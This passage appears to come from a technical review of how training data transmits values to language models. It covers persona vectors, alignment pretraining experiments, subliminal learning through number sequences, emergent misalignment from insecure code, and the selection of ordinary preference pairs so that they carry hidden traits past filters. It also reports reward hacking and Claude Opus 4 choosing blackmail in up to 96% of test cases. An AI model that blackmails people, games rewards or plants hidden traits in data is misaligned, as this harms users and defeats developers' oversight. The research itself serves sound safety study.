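Suppose $v$ stands for candour. If the training responses average 3.1 and the model's own responses average 2.4, the score is 0.7, which predicts that training will make the model more candid. Training responses that average 1.7 would score −0.7, which predicts a less candid model. The score therefore shows the direction of the predicted change, which a count of bits does not. It is zero when the training responses are as candid as the model's own. Chen and co-authors reported that the score could identify, before training, both datasets and single examples that would strengthen an unwanted trait such as sycophancy.

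The score works only for traits that someone has named. It also relies on training moving the model along the direction in which the data differ, which may not happen if the model learns some other feature of the same responses.

### Predicting transfer between values

In a harder test of persona vectors, Liu and colleagues computed a vector for each value and measured the cosine similarity of every pair. They then compared these similarities with how much training on one value had changed the other. They repeated the comparison using similarities in the wording of each value's description, the text of example responses, the weight differences after brief training, and the gradients of the DPO loss.

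The best activation-based methods reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual transfer between values, while similarity between the values' written descriptions reached only 0.05. Similar wording is therefore almost useless for predicting whether a model will learn two values together, and a developer who drafts a list of principles and checks its consistency by reading it over could easily miss conflicts.

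A correlation of 0.45 leaves about 80% of the variation in the rankings unexplained. No method based on similarity could have been perfect, because similarity is symmetric, while training on candour may affect tact more than training on tact affects candour. But such a method could still reach a correlation of about 0.89, so most of the error has some other cause.

Another result counts more against the idea of scoring data. The vectors came from generic examples of each value. When Liu and colleagues computed them from the actual preference pairs instead, persona vectors improved only slightly, possibly by chance, and the gradient method became significantly worse. They suggest that the generic examples have a clearer contrast. The method predicted a value's effects once the researchers knew which value the data taught, but it did not identify that value from the data.

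The vectors also helped predict how robustly models held combinations of values. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, with 12,000 preference pairs for each set. They then inserted a reply that violated the values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and asked the model to continue. Models trained on values with more similar persona vectors were more likely to return to those values (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions was not significantly related to this robustness. Since every set had the same amount of data in the same format, the differences in robustness must come from the combination of values.

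### Explanations and demonstrations

In Anthropic's experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, adding ethical reasoning to the training responses helped. A small dataset of advice to users also worked as well as a much larger one that resembled the test, so the amount of data cannot explain its success. In each advice example, the user can reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant helps the user think it through. The advice data differs from the test-like data in both content and format, since the assistant reasons about someone else's choice instead of making its own, and no run separated the effects of the two.

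Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original test, in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of cases. These models differ from the earlier ones in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the explanations.

Other researchers train the model on documents containing the explanations before training it on any demonstrations. Liu and colleagues describe two such studies from 2026. Chloe Li and co-authors trained models on synthetic documents about how a model follows its specification, so that later training on one of its rules would generalise to the rest. Desiree Cho and co-authors did something similar with documents that describe principles, and stated their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Constitutional midtraining: Content presence drives alignment gains*. In the shipping experiment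 by Baines and colleagues, such documents also determined which motive a model learned from identical demonstrations.

Explanations may not be necessary, though. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI with reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, rewarding traits such as honesty. They found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including some in fields the training had not covered, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*, models trained without any health or science data still did better on health benchmarks, and later harmful training had less effect on them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and receives a reward, so there is no fixed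 set of texts whose information a researcher could count beforehand.

### Documents about AI in pretraining

The largest controlled experiment went back to the start of training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to find out whether what a model reads about AI changes how it acts when told that it is an AI. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text, a stage known as midtraining. They made four versions:

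- one with ordinary data
- one without most of the text about AI, which meant replacing about 9% of the documents
- one with extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations
- one with the same proportion of documents in which AI systems behave badly

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues took the other 1,503 from a textbook, wrote no documents for them, and used them to check whether the effect generalised.

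The model with ordinary data chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing text about AI lowered this to 31%, adding documents about good behaviour lowered it to 9%, and adding documents about bad behaviour raised it to 51%. On the textbook questions, the first three rates were 40%, 22% and 6%, and documents about bad behaviour had no effect.

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same further training, with about 2.15 million demonstrations and 270,000 preference pairs. They also made versions in which the extra documents came only late in training. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action on the first set of questions.

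| Extra documents | Tokens of extra documents | Before demonstrations and preferences | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45% | 35% |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% |
| Good behaviour, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% |
| Good behaviour, after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 27% |
| Bad behaviour, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67% | 45% |
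| Bad behaviour, after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 74% | 46% |

The effect of the documents about good behaviour lasted through more than two million demonstrations, which is some of the better evidence that a change in a model's values can last. The timing of the documents mattered much more than their amount. Half a billion tokens at the very end of training did almost as well as eleven times as many spread throughout.

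The strangest result is in the fifth row, where a model trained throughout on documents about badly behaved AI ended up better behaved than one trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. When the same kind of documents came late in training, the model ended up worse behaved. Knowing whether documents show AI behaving well or badly is therefore not enough to reliably predict how they will affect the finished model's behaviour.

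Tice and colleagues also tried stories in place of the scenario documents. One set rewrote public-domain fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, to include a kind and reliable AI companion. It contained 881 million tokens, more than the scenario documents in midtraining, but did much less to improve the model's choices. The stories differ from the scenario documents in format, since many of their tokens go to plot and scenery, and in content, since they rarely involve the high-stakes decisions in the test. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario documents may have worked mainly because they resemble the test.

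The same concern applies to the main result. The textbook questions had no matching documents, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them in the same style as the other questions and on the same broad subject. On a personality test, models trained on text about good behaviour scored lower for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but broader traits such as agreeableness barely changed. Each version of the model also came from a single training run, and the models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

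### Documents that did not have the intended effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) followed up this work with OpenAI's own models. Documents about AI helped in chat settings and in some of the tests they closely resembled, but did not broadly improve results on tests of scheming, in which a model acts on its own over several steps. In most settings, documents about misaligned AI helped as much as documents about aligned AI, so much of the benefit may come from making the subject of AI conduct more prominent to the model.

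In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether documents could protect a model from bad lessons in later training. They studied reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. A model that learns to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that such exploits are acceptable prevents this spread. Jose and Stastny put the same message into documents that the model read before it was trained on tasks with flawed grading.

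The documents led the models to describe reward hacking favourably and to express more approval of their own exploits. But these models still became broadly misaligned after they learned to exploit the tasks, while models that received the message during training did not. Tice and colleagues likewise found that their documents about good behaviour did not protect against emergent misalignment.

Content and format both mattered here. The same message worked as an instruction during training but failed as a document beforehand. Jose and Stastny found that documents have predictable effects on later learning when they introduce new associations, but not when they have to override old ones, such as the link between cheating and being a bad AI. The dispatchers' charter in the shipping experiment was new to the models, which may be why documents had such a strong effect there.

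## Data whose visible content does not reveal the values it transmits

In most experiments so far, someone who read the training data could have guessed roughly how the model would change. In 2025, two groups published cases where reading the data would have helped much less. Alex Cloud and co-authors trained a model on lists of numbers that another model had written, and it came to share the other model's favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning. Jan Betley and co-authors trained models to write insecure code, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

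### Numbers from a model that loves cats

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure, which starts with two copies of the same model:

1. A system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) tells one copy, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short number sequences.
3. A filter discards every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
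4. The other copy, the student, trains on the remaining sequences without the teacher's prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

Cloud and co-authors found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and in Qwen2.5-7B for a few animals. Code and written reasoning could also transmit traits, and the traits could be misaligned behaviour as well as harmless preferences. The effect disappeared when they shuffled the numbers within each response, so it depends on more than which numbers the teacher favours.

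Rates of transmission vary widely with the training settings. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. A student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter, which can change each weight matrix in only one direction, named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 different sequences, both kinds of student acquired the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times transmitted it much less strongly to students with larger adapters.

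The starting model matters even more. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million of Qwen's sequences. The Qwen student named the cat in 57–80% of answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named it in a few percent of answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

A favourite animal is a poor proxy for a value, and the preference may not extend far beyond the training context. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt when training students on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. At one adapter size, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with that prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. A change that mostly disappears when a developer edits the system prompt hardly counts as value transmission under the definition used here.

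Nief and colleagues also concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, because it was strongest at medium adapter sizes and absent under full fine-tuning. They had used one learning rate for every size. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size, the smallest adapters transmitted the preference best, and full fine-tuning also transmitted it if there was enough data.

### A theorem about one small step

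Cloud and co-authors proved that, under certain conditions, training a student to imitate a teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the prompts. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates the result in only a few lines.

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that teacher and student share at the start, and suppose training then moves the teacher to $\theta_0 + d$. Let $z(\theta)$ be the model's outputs on the student's training prompts, and $J$ the derivative of those outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. If $d$ is small, the two models' outputs differ by

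$$z(\theta_0 + d) - z(\theta_0) \approx Jd.$$

The student minimises half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. At $\theta_0$ the gradient of this loss is $-J^\top J d$, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the student by

$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J d.$$

The product of this step with the teacher's own movement is

$$d^\top \Delta = \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\, \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

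To first order, the student therefore moves towards the teacher, unless the teacher's change had no effect on these outputs, in which case the student moves neither towards the teacher nor away from it.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and one output, with $d = (3, 1)$ and $J = (1, -1)$. The teacher's output changes by 2, and the student's step is proportional to $(2, -2)$. The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the dot product of $(2, -2)$ with $d$ is still positive, at $6 - 2 = 4$.

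If the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step on some loss, then $d$ points in the direction that lowers that loss. The student's step has a non-negative inner product with $d$, so it lowers the same loss or leaves it unchanged, even though the student never saw the teacher's training data. The subject of the prompts affects the student's step only through $J$.

The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights. The student's outputs then differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides $d$, and the product is no longer guaranteed to be positive. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the cat experiment, where the teacher's trait came from a prompt rather than a change to its weights.

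### From one step to a whole training run

Language models learn from sampled tokens, not from the teacher's raw outputs. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) derive the corresponding result for the log loss. The first step is proportional to $Fd$ plus noise, where $F$ is the average of $J^\top \Lambda J$ over token positions and $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the next-token probabilities. Since $\Lambda$ has no negative eigenvalues, $d^\top F d$ cannot be negative, but sampling noise can outweigh it until there are enough tokens to average the noise out.

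Chen and colleagues tested this with a teacher whose trait came from a single known vector added to its activations. The student could change only a vector of the same kind. It recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences when trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each token, but much less accurately when trained only on the sampled tokens, even with tens of thousands of sequences. In this setting, a small dataset contained enough information to identify the trait, and the extra data mainly reduced noise.

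The theorem covers only the first step of training. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed a small image classifier through its whole training. The network had one output for each of the ten handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same weights and was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

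At most steps, the gradient for imitating the teacher pointed very slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component, accuracy fell to 10%. The imitation loss curves with and without it were visually indistinguishable.

The theorem also does not guarantee an effect of useful size. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher on both digits and clothing, and taught it to confuse trousers with sandals. They then trained students to match only the teacher's outputs for digits. A narrow, fully connected student learned the confusion at about 41% of the teacher's rate, while small convolutional students learned almost none of it.

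### How numbers come to carry a preference

Amir Zur and co-authors proposed an early explanation in which some number tokens are entangled with animal names, so that raising the probability of one raises that of the other. Simon Schrodi and co-authors then showed that the student still picked up the teacher's animal preference without those tokens. They traced the transfer to the few positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers.

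Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute the effect to directions in the model's activations, similar to persona vectors. They calculated the average change that the cat prompt makes to the teacher's activations. Adding this vector to an unprompted teacher produced numbers that transmitted the preference, and removing it from a prompted teacher prevented nearly all of the transfer. Training on the numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. In their account, the vector affects how a model talks about animals and has accidental side effects on the numbers it writes. Those side effects differ between models, so the student needs to share the teacher's starting weights.

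Across 16 animals, the preferences that a vector could induce directly also tended to pass through numbers (correlation 0.75). For four animals, the vector had no effect, and the student did not pick up the preference. But Feng and colleagues later transmitted two of these four preferences, for rabbits and frogs, to the same Qwen model using a small adapter and a better learning rate, so a weak vector does not rule out transmission.

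Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the side effects are accidental or come from meaningful associations. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because cats supposedly have nine lives. If such associations were responsible, adding random noise to the weights should weaken the effect. Adding the same noise to teacher and student instead made the change in preference 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B.

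Feng and colleagues offer an explanation closer to the theories of compression. Small adapters, penalties on large weight changes and more distinct examples all strengthened the effect, and all discourage a model from memorising individual sequences. They hypothesise that adopting the teacher's preference is a simpler way to predict the numbers than memorising them. A more complex trait may need a larger adapter. In one of their tests, the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name, and students learned this habit best with adapters somewhat larger than the minimum.

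### Insecure code with and without a reason

Betley and co-authors fine-tuned models on examples in which the user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws. The models became more likely to give toxic or harmful answers to ordinary questions. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it, nor did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes.

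The teaching control is the more informative one for measuring alignment data because its responses contain the same insecure code as the dataset it is compared with. Only the requests differ, yet only one dataset changed the model's behavior on unrelated questions. A score computed from the responses alone would be identical for both.

The control also rules out the explanations that the models became misaligned just because they learned to write flawed code, or because any further training wears away earlier alignment training, since the control would have had the same effect. A more plausible explanation is that secretly giving flawed code to someone who wants working code is a hostile act, while giving it to a teacher who asked for it is not. Syla and Li (2026) suggest in their lecture notes, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, that the insecure code may have moved the model in a generally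 malicious direction. Jose and Stastny's result on reward hacking fits this explanation, because telling a model during training that exploits were acceptable kept the misconduct from spreading.

Feng and colleagues recount that Anna Soligo and co-authors kept misalignment narrow by penalising the model for departing from its original predictions. But related constraints made subliminal learning stronger, so a precaution against broad misalignment can worsen this other hidden effect.

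### Hidden traits in ordinary preference pairs

Both experiments used data made for the purpose. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, found that hidden effects can also come from ordinary preference data if someone chooses which pairs to keep. Their method, logit-linear selection, starts from a system prompt $s$ that describes a trait, such as loving owls, and scores each pair by how much this prompt favours the chosen response:

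$$w = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, s)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x, s)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}.$$

If the owl prompt raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 0.3 and that of the rejected response by 0.1, the score is 0.2. The score is the same difference of log ratios that appears in the DPO loss, with the prompted model in place of the trained one. A model that loves owls would therefore already have a low DPO loss on high-scoring pairs.

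The method rests on the observation that a language model's log-probabilities are approximately products of two vectors,

$$\log \pi(y \mid x, s) \approx \phi(s)^\top \psi(x, y),$$

with around 10,000 dimensions. Nearly every pair then has some slight positive or negative correlation with any given trait, even if its text has nothing to do with that trait. Keeping only the pairs with the largest positive correlations lets thousands of slight effects add up.

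Training on selected pairs gave models a preference for an animal, the persona of an evil ruler, or a habit of replying in a language absent from the data. According to Syla and Li, the researchers first removed examples directly related to the trait. Unlike most subliminal learning through numbers, the effect also appeared in models from other families. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used the method to find subsets of the Tulu 2.5 preference data that increased sycophancy or misalignment, which are much closer to values than a preference for an animal is.

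Feng and colleagues selected 15,000 pairs from SHP to transmit a love of owls. Student models barely acquired the preference when DPO's $\beta$ was 0.02, but raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened it. A higher $\beta$ is supposed to keep a model closer to its reference, so a developer who raises it as a precaution could strengthen the hidden trait.

Sometimes the visible content contains traces of a supposedly hidden trait. Andrew Draganov and co-authors had a teacher model with a hidden loyalty, such as to Catholicism, answer everyday instructions, then used a language model to remove every answer that seemed to show the loyalty. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired it, even when they came from other model families. Feng and colleagues later found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one answer in 200. When they filtered newly generated answers with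 a different judge, students with the smallest adapters named Catholicism about half as often.

### Applying the measures

Nobody appears to have computed V-information, EDL or epiplexity for either the number sequences or the insecure code. Some experiments measured losses, gradients or activations on the number data, so it is partly known how a few scores would probably behave.

| Score | Numbers from a teacher with a trait | Insecure code with and without the teaching request |
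|---|---|---|
| V-information from a separate small model | Little or nothing about the trait (inferred) | About the same for both (inferred) |
| Loss during training | Does not track the trait (measured) | Probably higher at first without the teaching request (inferred) |
| Starting model's gradients | A weak trace of the trait (measured) | Might differ (inferred) |
| Starting model's activations | No trace in one study (measured) | Might differ (inferred) |
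| Search for a prompt that explains the data | Usually names the trait (measured) | Might describe a malicious programmer (inferred) |

V-information does not capture habits that appear in the responses regardless of the prompt, so it should miss both the teacher's love of cats and the flaws in the insecure code. A researcher could instead train a classifier to distinguish the cat-loving teacher's numbers from a neutral model's, and it might succeed. This would require a clean dataset for comparison, and the resulting number of bits would not identify the trait as a love of cats. Some indirect evidence suggests that other models detect little in these numbers. Hadley and Gultepe report that the language models Cloud and co-authors used as judges failed to identify the trait. Blank and colleagues found that steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen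 model with the same trait.

When logit-linear selection keeps only preference pairs with positive scores, the chosen response is always the one that the owl prompt favours more. A predictor that could run the scoring model with and without that prompt would get every label right, so by definition each label would have 1 bit of V-information. The same would be true of pairs selected for cruelty. A small separate model could not compute the score in either case.

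Experiments have shown that scores based on loss can fail to distinguish students that acquired what the data transmits from students that did not. In the digit experiment, the loss curves were nearly identical for students that could read digits and students that could not, so a code length computed from those curves would be nearly identical too. Blank and colleagues reached a similarly low training loss with two kinds of optimiser, but only one transmitted the preference. In the experiment with French answers, fully fine-tuned students matched the teacher's predictions as closely as students with adapters did, but they did not acquire the habit.

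A loss-based score might do better on the insecure code. An aligned model presumably gives flawed code a lower probability when nobody has asked for it, so the harmful dataset would start with a higher loss and could have a higher EDL than the teaching version. But one could not tell from a higher EDL that the trained model would give harmful advice on other subjects.

The theorem gives a reason to examine the starting model's gradients, and the results are encouraging but weak. Blank and colleagues compared gradients on the cat-lover's numbers with gradients on neutral ones, and the difference pointed slightly along the teacher's vector. Hadley and Gultepe found that average gradients correlated with the teacher's vector when the trait came from such a vector rather than a prompt. They found no such correlation in activations, so a persona-vector score could miss a trait that gradients reveal.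 Chen and colleagues found that the first gradient aligns poorly with the trait. Partly undoing the effect of $F$ improved the alignment, but they used the known answer to choose the strength of the correction.

Influence functions might also detect the effect if the validation set asked about favourite animals, but the developer would have to suspect the trait already to include such questions. With alignments as slight as those in the digit experiment, a single example's score would probably be indistinguishable from noise, though an average over the whole dataset might not be.

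Hu and colleagues avoid that requirement by searching for a system prompt that makes the data more probable. They prove that, for unfiltered samples, no prompt has a lower expected loss than the teacher's own. For numbers generated by teachers that each favored one of four animals, the starting model's average loss was 0.516 with its default prompt and 0.410 with the teacher's. Their method first finds a string of artificial token vectors that lowers the loss, then has the model describe the vectors in words and keeps the sentences that lower the loss most. The resulting prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) similarly reports recovering a teacher's hidden vector from the teacher's data and describing it in words.

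This suggests a different use for epiplexity given a pretrained model. If Hu and colleagues' losses are per token and in natural logarithms, as is usual, the teacher's prompt saves about 0.15 bits per token. A prompt that takes 300 bits to encode would therefore save more bits than it uses after about 2,000 tokens. The best program for a large set of these numbers might then be little more than the teacher's prompt applied to the starting model. Its length would be a few hundred bits whether the prompt expressed a love of cats or of cruelty, but a person could read the program to find out which it expressed.

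Reading the data correctly isn't enough to predict what a training run will transmit. Hu and colleagues recovered the trait from some datasets that had no effect on students under the standard procedure. When they trained only the student's embedding matrix, which converts tokens into vectors, some models that had shown no sign of subliminal learning acquired the trait.
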